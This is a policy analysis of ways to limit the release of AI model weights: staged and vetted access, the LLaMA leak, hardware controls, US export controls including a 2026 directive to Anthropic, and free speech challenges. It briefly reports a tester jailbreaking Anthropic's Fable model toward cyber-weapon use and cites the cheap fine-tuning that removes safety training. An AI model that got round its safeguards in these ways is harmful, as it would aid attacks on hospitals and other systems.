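Accounts conflict over what the government asked for in return. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and then confine it to a small team working closely with the agency. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported a request to pause, and said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. He wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back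 several models, and compared the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reports that the agency has since disputed reports that it requested a pause.

If VandeHei is right, Conner's complaint about hidden pressure applies to the NSA as well as the Commerce Department. But the case also shows why officials value early access. The models were closed and unreleased, so a few people could control who learned of the weaknesses. If a developer had published the weights of a model that could find them, anyone with enough computing power could have looked for them too, and keeping the companies' methods secret would have achieved much less.

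The repairs will take far longer than any review under the June order. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have unusual resources and knew about the problem before almost anyone else, expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Defenders can learn from a 30-day test that they need to prepare for a problem of this kind, but the developer would have to hold back the weights for many months to give them enough time.

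## Delayed and restricted distribution

A developer can hold back a model's weights for months and still let some people use the model. Defenders might get hosted access first, or a few trusted laboratories might receive the file. Developers, platforms and cloud companies have several such options, which they can combine:

| Option | Who runs it | How it works | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access first, weights later | Developer | Defenders use the model to find and fix flaws before anyone can download it | A rival publishes an equal model, or nobody uses the time |
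| Weights for vetted recipients | Developer, perhaps with a government | Approved researchers, allies or defenders get the file | One recipient leaks it |
| Identity checks | Hosting platform | Users prove who they are before they download | Someone passes the check and reposts the file |
| Removal | Platforms and cloud companies | They delete the file or stop hosting the model | Existing copies keep circulating |
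| Smaller or filtered version | Developer | The public gets a less dangerous model | Users restore what is missing, or a rival publishes a full version |
| Controls in hardware | Chip makers, under agreed rules | Chips record or limit what people run on them | Old chips and other manufacturers remain outside |

### Hosted access before the weights

OpenAI used an early form of delayed release for its language model GPT-2. According to Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* (2026), the company said in 2019 that the model was too dangerous to release immediately because it might lead to a flood of fake news, spam and impersonation scams. OpenAI then published the weights over nine months, starting with less powerful versions, and used the intervals to look for problems. The forum post *Staged release* notes that the term "staged release" has since become vaguer and now usually means offering a hosted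 model to a small group before everyone else.

Thinking Machines has proposed a staged release for open models. Selected defenders would get hosted access first so they could repair their systems. Vetted defenders could also fine-tune the model on the company's machines, for example to build tools that detect attacks, and vetted safety researchers could study its internal workings. The public would then get monitored access, and the company would publish the weights only if the evidence by then supported it. The company has not yet said what evidence would be enough to move from one stage to the next.

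Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, used a mathematical model to show why defenders should go first. An attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit. A defender has to find the flaw, write a fix, test it and distribute it, and then wait for people to install it. In the model, each side has a certain chance of completing its current step each week. A step with a 25% weekly chance takes four weeks on average, so adding up the steps gives the average time for the whole task. The estimated chances for Claude Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, give these results for a single flaw:

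| Who has the newer model | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender distributes a fix after |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Neither | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Defender only | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

The defender finishes first only if the attacker is limited to the older AI model. If both sides have the newer one, both work faster, but the attacker still has fewer steps to complete. Even after the defender distributes a fix, the calculation allows another nine weeks for everyone to install it, based on an industry average of 63 days to repair a known flaw.

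Landolt and colleagues' full calculation, which also lets attackers work backwards from a published fix, put the best head start for defenders at about 168 days. This reduced the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with releasing the model to everyone at once. The finding that some head start is best is more reliable than the number of days. The team estimated the weekly chances by asking an AI model to answer as five kinds of security expert, and assumed a value for the drawbacks of delay. When the team varied the estimated chances, some head start was still best in 80% to 95% of cases.

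While access to Mythos Preview was still restricted, Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6.

Most companies that have offered a hosted model before publishing its weights have not given defenders this kind of head start. Meta and Moonshot opened their hosted models to the public, so attackers could also use them, within the limits of the companies' filters and monitoring. Such a delay still gives the developer time to observe misuse, but it protects defenders only as far as those safeguards work.

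### A 90-day delay with a rival on day 60

Suppose a new model can find serious flaws in 10,000 hospital and company systems. On day 0, the developer gives defenders hosted access, and it plans to publish the weights on day 90. Attackers cannot access the hosted service. Each month, the owners patch 30% of the systems that are still vulnerable. On day 60, another company publishes an open model equally good at hacking.

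| Day | Vulnerable systems if fixes are ready at once | Vulnerable systems if fixes take 30 days to write |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 30 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
| 60 | 4,900 | 7,000 |
| 90 | 3,430 | 4,900 |

If the developer had published the weights on day 0, attackers could have started on all 10,000 vulnerable systems. If fixes are ready at once, the 90-day delay reduces that number to 3,430, provided no rival model appears. If attackers get an equally capable rival model on day 60, they can start while 4,900 systems are still vulnerable, so the delay protects 5,100. Owners keep patching during the last 30 days, but withholding the original model no longer helps.

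The delay helps less if fixes take a month to write. Owners would then have patched only 3,000 systems by day 60, and if the rival had arrived on day 30, the delay would have protected no systems. The delay would also achieve very little if owners were slow. At 5% a month, they would patch fewer than 1,000 systems in 60 days. If an equally capable open model is already public on day 0, the delay gives owners no head start. This was the case for general ability when Amazon released Ergo.

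A real rival might take longer than 60 days to match a leading model at hacking. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites the British estimate that open models are four to seven months behind in this area. If that continues, a 90-day delay for a model as good as the best closed ones would probably be useful for all 90 days. Landolt and colleagues, whose model leaves out competition between developers, recommend 168 days. That is in the middle of the British range, so a rival might well catch up before the delay ends.

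A developer could set a deadline for publishing the weights and publish sooner if tests showed that a new open model was as dangerous as its own. This would limit the commercial cost of waiting and partly address Hedlin's warning that the United States will cede the world's open-model ecosystem to China unless it makes safer open models a national priority.

The case for eventually publishing a model is weaker when the danger is biological, because people can rarely develop a vaccine in a few months. *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that refusals can reduce biological risk without hurting defenders much, which is harder in cybersecurity. But refusals are dependable only while the model is hosted. A developer might therefore keep a model with dangerous biological knowledge hosted indefinitely and publish a version without that knowledge.

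### The LLaMA leak of 2023

Meta tested vetted access, perhaps unintentionally, with its first LLaMA model. It announced LLaMA in February 2023 in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion weights. Researchers could apply for access, and Meta said it would decide case by case. Those it approved received the complete model files.

On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a link to LLaMA's weights on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. The link was to a torrent, which lets people who download a file share pieces of it with one another, so deleting the file from one website does not stop its spread. Someone also proposed adding the link to Meta's page on the code-sharing site GitHub.

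Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but said its approach still balanced responsibility and openness. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* quotes Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution as saying that the model was now in "the worst place of all". Researchers who respected Meta's terms still had to wait for approval, while anyone willing to ignore the terms could download the model.

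Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Zuckerberg on 6 June. They called the leak regrettable but predictable, and said Meta appeared not to have done any meaningful risk assessment (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, 2023). The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and what it had done to stop the weights from spreading. They also asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers hosted access, or letting them run the model in a sandbox, a closed environment on Meta's own machines.

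The senators did not oppose openness in general, and accepted that outside researchers can find flaws and that open models can keep a few companies from dominating AI. VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reports that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science at a company meeting. Meta later stopped requiring individual approval and released its Llama models to the general public, which removed the risk of a leak because access was no longer restricted.

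### Whether better security changes the lesson

Some researchers still recommend vetted downloads. *Beyond the Binary*, a 2025 report from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes tying a model's openness to how well its developer can show that it is safe. Most models could remain open. A model above a risk threshold but with clear scientific value would go only to researchers whose credentials the developer had checked. If no form of release was safe, the developer would withhold the model.

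The report bases its idea of vetted access on medical research, where scientists must apply and meet security standards to use dbGaP, an American database of genetic information, or the UK Biobank. It recommends sandboxes for people who don't need the weights themselves.

The strongest objection to restricted distribution is that a single leak defeats it. If each recipient has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the file in a given year, whether through carelessness, theft or intent, the chance of at least one leak that year is 2% with 20 recipients and 63% with 1,000. Making each recipient ten times less likely to leak the file would reduce the 63% to about 10%, which is still high if the leak could help someone start an epidemic.

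Restricted distribution could work better than it did for LLaMA, whose weights leaked, if security is stronger, there are few recipients and the restriction is temporary. A handful of allied government laboratories could keep the weights on isolated machines, as they do with other secrets. If the developer planned to publish after 90 days and the weights leaked on day 20, defenders would lose 70 days of preparation. Permanently limiting access to thousands of university researchers would probably fail, because the weights would have to stay secure for years.

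Sandboxes avoid much of the problem because researchers never receive the model file. But they make researchers less independent, since a developer could cut off access for anyone who published an embarrassing result. *Beyond the Binary* also acknowledges that sandboxes and vetting need continuing investment and monitoring.

Casper and colleagues discuss several technical alternatives to trusting the recipient:

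- The developer could hide a different mark in each copy of the weights. This might identify the person who leaked it, but researchers have struggled to make marks both hard to notice and hard to remove.
- It could give users most of the model and keep the rest on its own server. Attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part, and the constant communication with the server slows the model down.
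- It could lock the model to approved machines, which would exclude researchers who cannot afford the special hardware.
- It could encrypt the model so that it works only on inputs the developer has also encrypted. Current methods handle tens of millions of weights, whereas Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion.

Users cannot run a split, locked or encrypted model freely, so these three methods are best suited to the period before full release.

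A second objection applies even without leaks. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting access to one company's model controls a dangerous ability or only decides who can use it easily. When OpenAI restricted its own model for cybersecurity work in April 2026, experts told Tech Brew that open models would eventually match such abilities. GLM-5.3 came close within months. Vetting is therefore most useful while a model is clearly ahead of anything people can download.

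The tiers in *Beyond the Binary* also depend on good tests, which few developers have run. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one met the evaluation standards the paper proposes, and most met none. A developer that has not tested what its model can do after hostile fine-tuning has no sound basis for choosing a tier.

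### Identity checks and removal

Before allowing a download, a hosting platform could ask users for identification, compare them with sanctions lists and record who took a copy. This would probably discourage casual misuse and help investigators after an attack. But one approved user, who could be using a stolen identity, is enough to repost the file where others can download it without a check. If many thousands of people may download a model, this is a form of vetted access with less thorough screening.

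Removing a model after release has similar limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that removal by platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Removal affects only people who do not yet have a copy. It may prevent most downloads if the platform acts within an hour, but after a month it will mainly inconvenience people who look for the model later.

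Platforms also have to find the dangerous models first. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count of more than two million public models on Hugging Face in 2025. Casper and colleagues report that such platforms struggle to identify models that break their rules. Hugging Face uses an automatic scanner called Guardian, which has found technical weaknesses in thousands of models. But scanning a file for hidden malicious code is much easier than finding out whether the model would help someone make a pathogen.

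Platforms have a better chance of recognising copies of a model they have already removed. Researchers have developed methods for inferring whether one model descends from another by comparing their weights, so renaming a file would not necessarily hide it. Platforms could share this information and remove copies together, but they would still miss copies distributed through torrents or hosted on websites in countries that do not cooperate.

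Cloud companies can stop offering a dangerous model as a hosted service. For a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, this would matter more than deleting the model file, because few people own the hardware to run it. An attacker could still rent a server and install the model privately. The cloud company could detect this only by inspecting what customers run, which hospitals and banks would have good reason to resist.

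### Smaller and filtered versions

A developer can also publish a less capable model and offer the full one only as a hosted service, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and Meta did with Muse Glimmer. This lowers the danger at first, but small models can also run on ordinary computers, where no cloud company can monitor their use. Gomes points to Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, which came with compressed versions and official instructions for running them locally.

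Filtering the training data is more precise and, at least for specialised biology, could work well alongside vetting. The public could download the filtered model, while vetted virologists used the full one in a sandbox. Few users would lose anything they needed, and a leak of the public version would not matter.

### Controls in hardware

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting the distribution of weights may hide risks instead of reducing them. Gomes expects that if countries that depend on open models lose access to them, people will turn to unofficial copies, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western rules, where nobody can monitor them.

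The evidence for this is suggestive. In one survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or knew that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned. This shows that people evade bans on convenient tools, but it is weak evidence that an attacker denied a dangerous model would find an equally good one. Gomes also cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. That case is at least as much a warning about hardware controls as about model controls.

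Gomes nevertheless proposes to govern the chips, because weights are easy to copy and chips are not. One design, called FlexHEG, puts a chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks whether the chip's use complies with agreed rules. It could confirm, for instance, that a training run stayed below a certain size without revealing the model or the data. Gomes suggests three rules to begin with:

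1. Chips keep a signed record of every training run above a set size.
2. The most capable models run only on approved installations, so that nobody can make unauthorised copies.
3. Chips report regularly that they are following the rules, and lose some functions if they don't.

A chip without an internet connection could use a licence that its owner renews from time to time.

The first rule would miss the removal of a model's safety training, which is the change that matters most for misuse. Gomes cites an experiment that did this with ten examples for less than 20 cents. A training run that small would fall far below any practical threshold for keeping records. The second rule would do more, but a model that runs only on approved installations is no longer open in the usual sense. A government would still be restricting access, by controlling the machines that run the model instead of the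 distribution of its files.

The controls would also be difficult to adopt widely. Existing chips would keep working for years without them. Adding them to new chips would require the cooperation of Nvidia, which designs most advanced AI chips, and TSMC, which makes them. China would have to take part as well, since Kimi K3.1 Pro can run on Huawei's hardware. The secure areas in today's chips are mostly in general-purpose processors, and in tests with DeepSeek models, ordinary AI chips were about 12 times as fast on average.

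The controls could also threaten privacy and political freedom. A government able to limit dangerous computing could use the same power to watch researchers, favour certain companies or shut down a critic's machines. To reduce this risk, Gomes wants several parties to approve any shutdown, much as more than one person has to authorise the use of a nuclear weapon. The proposal also includes public logs, rules that expire unless renewed, and a formal role for civil society groups. These protections would make abuse harder, but they require international agreement of a kind that governments have not yet reached on AI. Hardware controls will therefore have to wait for future generations of chips, and they cannot replace a decision about whether to release a model that is ready now.

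### What a government could add

Governments could make delayed release work better without forbidding anything, for example by keeping a shared list of vetted users. At present, a hospital or water company that wants early access may have to satisfy each developer separately. A government could check it once and let all participating developers rely on the result. *Beyond the Binary* recommends pairing AI safety institutes with national security agencies, which could help with vetting because the agencies know about threats that a company's own checks would miss. The list should include small organisations as well as large contractors, and anyone left off should be able to appeal, since officials could otherwise use the list to reward their friends.

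Companies could also use legal protection for sharing information about threats. When one cloud company closes an attacker's account, the attacker can open another elsewhere the same day. The first company may hesitate to warn its competitors for fear of breaking privacy or competition law, or of being sued by a customer it wrongly accused. A law could protect companies that share specific technical evidence of an attack, but forbid them to pass on customers' conversations in bulk. *Beyond the Binary* also calls for national systems for reporting AI incidents, which would give companies a place to send such evidence. These measures would not reveal what people do with private copies of a model.

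Giving researchers computing power would make restrictions easier to accept. *Beyond Release* (2025) points out that published weights are of little use to people without the machines to run them. A university might therefore prefer free time on a public computer, with a powerful model already installed, to weights it cannot run. Gomes expects subsidised access of this kind to keep more activity where someone can monitor it. A publicly run sandbox would also make researchers less dependent on the developer whose model they were criticising.

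Money for repairs might do even more. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* argues that Europe should strengthen its defences while supporting its own open models, because a single serious incident could discredit openness. Landolt and colleagues found that the speed at which defenders write and test fixes affected the number of successful attacks more than any other ability in their model. In the 90-day example, if a government helped owners patch 50% of vulnerable systems each month instead of 30%, only 2,500 would remain vulnerable when the rival arrived on day 60. At the slower rate, 3,430 would remain after the full 90 days, even with no rival.

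## Legal controls on releasing weights

A developer that rejects every voluntary arrangement can still publish its weights unless the law prohibits it. The United States has no law written specifically to prevent this, so the debate has centred on export controls, which Cremean (2026) describes as federal regulations that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology and information across borders. American officials have applied these controls to advanced AI chips since 2022, and in June 2026 they used them for the first time to cut off access to an AI model.

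### What counts as an export

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It keeps a list of sensitive items, each with a classification number. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination country, who will receive it and how they will use it. Anyone who wilfully breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years.

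Export rules cover information as well as objects, and an export can happen without anything leaving the country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A foreign person here means someone who is neither a U.S. citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. If a company in California gives controlled plans to an Indian engineer on a temporary visa, the law treats this as sending the plans to India.

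Export controls do not cover published technology, meaning technology that the public can get and is free to pass on. A scientist can therefore publish an article that engineers in Beijing will read, even if emailing them the same material before publication would have required a licence.

Suppose officials put an American model's weights on the control list. The law would then treat the developer's actions in different ways:

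| What the developer does | Treatment under export law |
|---|---|
| Sends the weights to a laboratory abroad | Export |
| Gives the weights to a foreign employee in California | Deemed export |
| Answers a foreign customer through a hosted service | Disputed since June 2026 |
| Posts the weights for anyone to download and share | Outside the rules |

WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) points out that the last row depends on the terms of the model's licence. Muse Spark Open's licence, for example, requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement with Meta. A government lawyer might argue that this requirement restricts further distribution, and that the weights are therefore not legally "published" even though anyone can download them.

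Export law is poorly suited to public release because, according to Just Security, it was designed for separate transfers between known parties. An official deciding whether to allow the export of a machine to a laboratory in Brazil can investigate the laboratory. When a developer posts model weights on Hugging Face, there is no customer to investigate, and the weights are available in every country at once. A licence that allowed the upload but forbade downloads in China would achieve little, since someone in Canada could pass the weights on. Officials would have to allow or block publication for everyone, including Americans.

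The exclusion for published technology is in the department's regulations, so officials can change it, and they have made exceptions before. Some published encryption software is still subject to conditions. Since 2020 the rules have also covered files that a 3D printer or similar machine can use to make a gun, even if the files are already online. Officials could probably write a similar exception for dangerous model weights without asking Congress, although it would face a free speech challenge.

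### The 2025 rule on model weights

In the Biden administration's last week, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to the export control list, under a new classification, 4E091. The bureau treated the amount of computation as a reasonable proxy for a model's ability, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

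A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* reports that officials would normally have approved applications to export to 18 close partners, such as Japan and Britain, and refused them for everywhere else. Regular employees of companies based in the United States or a partner country would have needed no licence, so a French engineer at an American developer could have kept working with the weights.

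The bureau's main concern was theft, because a thief can copy weights and send them anywhere instantly. It therefore controlled where companies stored the weights and placed no new limits on hosted access. A business in Kenya could have used an American model over the internet, but the developer would have needed a licence to store the weights on a server in Nairobi.

The rule did not cover open-weight models. The bureau described this as its general practice and cited NTIA's 2024 report, which had found too little evidence to justify restrictions. A developer could therefore have legally published its weights for anyone to download, even when sending them to one trusted partner without a licence might have been illegal. The rule did not stop a company that had decided to publish, though few companies would give away a model worth billions of dollars just to avoid applying for a licence.

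According to Perkins Coie, the 4E091 control did not apply to closed models less powerful than the most powerful open model, even if their developers had used more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train them. This exemption fits the idea of marginal risk, because guarding a closed model achieves little if anyone can download a better one. It also meant that a developer in any country could have loosened American controls by publishing a strong enough model.

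The rule's effect would have depended heavily on how officials compared models. If they had used computation, the rule's own proxy for capability, an efficiently trained open model could have matched closed models without raising the threshold for restrictions. Officials might then have kept restricting closed models no better than one already on Hugging Face. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, uses about 104 billion weights at a time. By the usual rule of thumb, Moonshot would have had to train it on some 160 trillion tokens, far more than developers normally use, to reach 10<sup>26</sup> calculations.

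Companies would have had to comply with the 2025 rule from 15 May. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said had stifled innovation. According to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025), Michael Kratsios said in August that policymakers in Washington had been "debating a ban on open weight models" a year earlier, and that the administration had changed course from its first day. The rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, until the Bureau of Industry and Security removed it in November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

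### The directive to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence before any export or transfer of the models to a foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans.

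Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on a single company, privately and with immediate effect. The department has sent such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. In Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Brian Egan calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented, because it applied to every foreign national, including those living in the United States.

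The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes both accounts. David Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the tester had found a narrow jailbreak, which exposed a few minor software flaws the government already knew about, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them.

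The central legal question was whether a foreigner who types a question into a hosted model receives an export. According to Harvard Law Review, this is doubtful because the user sees only the answer and never the weights, architecture or code. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in a 2016 rule that merely having potential access to a technology is not a release of it. The bureau also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that lawmakers thought existing law did not cover such access.

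The government could argue that access to a model is nearly as good as possession, because a rival can use distillation to rebuild some of the model's abilities from its answers. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can reconstruct something like a program's source code from the finished program, but the regulations still don't count it as a deemed export to give the finished program to a foreigner in the United States. Rozenshtein raises the possibility that individual answers could count as controlled technology, for example if they contain information needed to build a cyber weapon. That might support a control on certain answers, but Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole.

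The provision that Lutnick cited was also an odd choice because it concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, whereas the letter applied to foreigners regardless of nationality or occupation. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the models and their answers were protected information.

The restriction did not last long. In late June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts the number at around 100. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks. The company began restoring access the next day. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues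 that the restriction was hard to sustain while people could get similar abilities elsewhere.

Export law is easier to apply to model weights than to enforce once the weights have been published. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export law, because the file is the technology itself. If Anthropic had emailed its weights abroad, few lawyers would have doubted that this was an export. But the government could withdraw Fable 5 overnight only because Anthropic had kept the file on its own machines. If Lutnick had sent the same letter to a company that had published its weights a week earlier, the company could have closed its own hosted service, but every downloaded copy would have kept working.

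A letter sent before publication could have more effect. The developer might reply that the regulations do not cover published weights, so it needs no licence. But a company with government contracts and a large legal department would probably wait while the lawyers argued, and that alone could delay the release by weeks.

### Where export controls can still act

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work only at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is something that many people need and few can supply. Published weights are not a chokepoint, because anyone who has a copy can supply everyone else. Unpublished weights are one, because the developer has the only copies. Advanced chips and the large data centres that contain them are also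 chokepoints.

Chinese companies had been able to rent American chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule of November 2026 requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. A centre that already serves such customers has 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, although American companies that report their shipments are exempt. Kratsios said Moonshot had used Nvidia chips in Thailand to build Kimi K3.

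If the rule works, it could slow the training of the next Chinese open models and give defenders longer to prepare for them. It will do little to reduce misuse of existing ones. In Epoch AI's experiment, a working attack on Firefox took about $1,000 of computing, far too little for any rule aimed at data centres to cover.

Critics think controls on the models themselves would do more harm than good. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* argues that they would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would end open access. Foreign users could still steal the file or get it through an intermediary, as smugglers have done with chips. The controls would also not stop an American from using an American model to attack a hospital in Ohio. The last point is hard to answer because export law regulates where technology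 goes and who receives it, while a model's danger depends on what people do with it.

The article proposes judging each model by its own risks, with independent oversight of the developers' assessments. Only vetted researchers would get the most dangerous models. This avoids sorting users by nationality, but weights shared only with approved researchers can still leak, as LLaMA's did.

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends that the government abandon export controls that miss their aims and impose serious costs, and focus instead on the companies that provide access to models. A rule could require these companies to watch for attacks whether the model came from California or Beijing, though it would not cover private copies.

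### Whether a ban would work

A ban would go further than export controls by forbidding publication or use outright, whatever the user's nationality. Whether the government could enforce it depends on whose behaviour it tried to change:

| What the government forbids | Who would probably obey | Effect on an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a new American model | Nearly all American developers | Has to steal the weights or wait for an equal foreign model |
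| Hosting a model that is already public | American platforms and cloud companies | Has to find the file elsewhere and another place to run it |
| Downloading or using a foreign model | Businesses with lawyers | Very little |

Legal controls on releasing weights would be fairly easy to enforce against the leading American developers. There are only a few of these companies, because training a leading model takes enormous computing power, and they have offices, bank accounts and executives whom the threat of prison would deter. Officials would learn of a violation within hours because the weights would be published openly. They could then punish the company, but they could not recover the weights.

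The US government has much less power over foreign developers. It could make it harder for Moonshot to do business with American companies, through measures like those officials considered after Kimi K3, but it cannot order a company in Beijing to withhold its weights. It could order Hugging Face, an American company, to delete Moonshot's models, but users would then turn to torrents or to ModelScope, a similar platform run by Alibaba. The United States does not filter its citizens' internet connections as China does, and building a system to block downloads of AI models would go much further than any ban that supporters have in mind.

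A ban on using a model would be even harder to enforce, because nobody outside a company can see which files are on its disks. Officials would mostly catch businesses that mentioned the model in their advertising or told an auditor about it. They would also have to decide which models the ban covered, since a banned model that has been fine-tuned and renamed no longer matches the original file.

The people a ban on using a public model is meant to stop are the least likely to obey it. A gang that hacks hospitals for ransom already risks long prison sentences, so the further offence of using an unlicensed model would hardly deter it. Suppose 20,000 American firms and 200 criminal groups use a public Chinese model, and a ban persuades 95% of the firms but only 5% of the criminal groups to stop. Then 19,000 firms lose the model, including some that used it to find flaws in their own software,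 while 190 criminal groups continue to use it.

A ban on publishing a new model can delay criminals' access to it, whereas a ban on models that are already public mainly affects people who obey it. If the ban stops an American company from publishing a model better than any other open one, no criminal has a copy yet, so all 200 groups have to do without it until someone steals the weights or another country's developer catches up. Lawful users lose the open version for the same period, but can use the model as a hosted service if the developer offers one.

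### Whether publishing weights is free speech

A developer could challenge a ban or a licensing system under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. This is one of the stronger grounds available. Courts have tended to uphold agencies' export decisions, as Cremean notes. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts most of the Commerce Department's decisions from the usual court review of government agencies, but a constitutional claim can still go ahead.

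The closest precedents come from a dispute over encryption in the 1990s, when the government classed strong encryption software as a weapon or a sensitive export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program and wanted to publish its source code, the version that programmers write and read. Officials told him he needed a licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three judges on a federal appeals court ruled for him. They found that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas. They also found that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint (a requirement to get official permission before speaking), because officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and were not subject to proper review by a court.

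Bernstein's victory is a weaker precedent than people often suggest. The appeals court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case with more judges, and the government relaxed its rules before the larger panel could decide. The original judges had also stressed that their ruling did not cover all software.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. US export rules let him export a printed chapter containing the code, but he needed a licence to put the same code online. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges added that code also makes a computer do things, and that courts should consider this when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. They sent the case back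 to a lower court without deciding whether the rules were lawful.

Supporters of open release can argue that weights deserve at least the same protection. In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) says that a developer makes expressive choices when it selects training data, sets a model's goals and designs its guardrails, much as an editor does when deciding what to print. Barthold also relies on the public's right to receive information from any source, which could matter for a ban on Chinese models. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. An article in Lawfare goes further and argues that language models have a strong claim to be "pure speech", since they are models of expression. A court that agreed would uphold a restriction only if it served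 a compelling purpose in the least restrictive way.

The opposing argument is that weights communicate nothing to a reader. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) distinguishes source code, which people use to express ideas to one another, from weights, which mainly instruct a machine. A programmer can learn how Bernstein's method works by reading his code, but nobody could learn Moonshot's ideas by reading Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, which would fill 2.8 billion pages at a thousand weights to the page. The training process also set the individual numbers automatically, so no person wrote them.

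Scientists study weights with software to find out how a model works, and they need the weights to check published results. When Ai2 released Olmicro with its training data, it was communicating with other scientists in much the way Bernstein wanted to. A gang that posts a model with its refusals removed, so that others can use it for break-ins, has a far weaker claim to First Amendment protection. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a model's answers are not well described as one person communicating with another, but accepts that some laws on weights could still be unconstitutional.

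A licensing system might raise First Amendment problems even if weights are not speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They still classify a restriction on open release as a prior restraint by an administrative agency. A court could reach the same conclusion by considering how people use the model, since many use it to write and find information.

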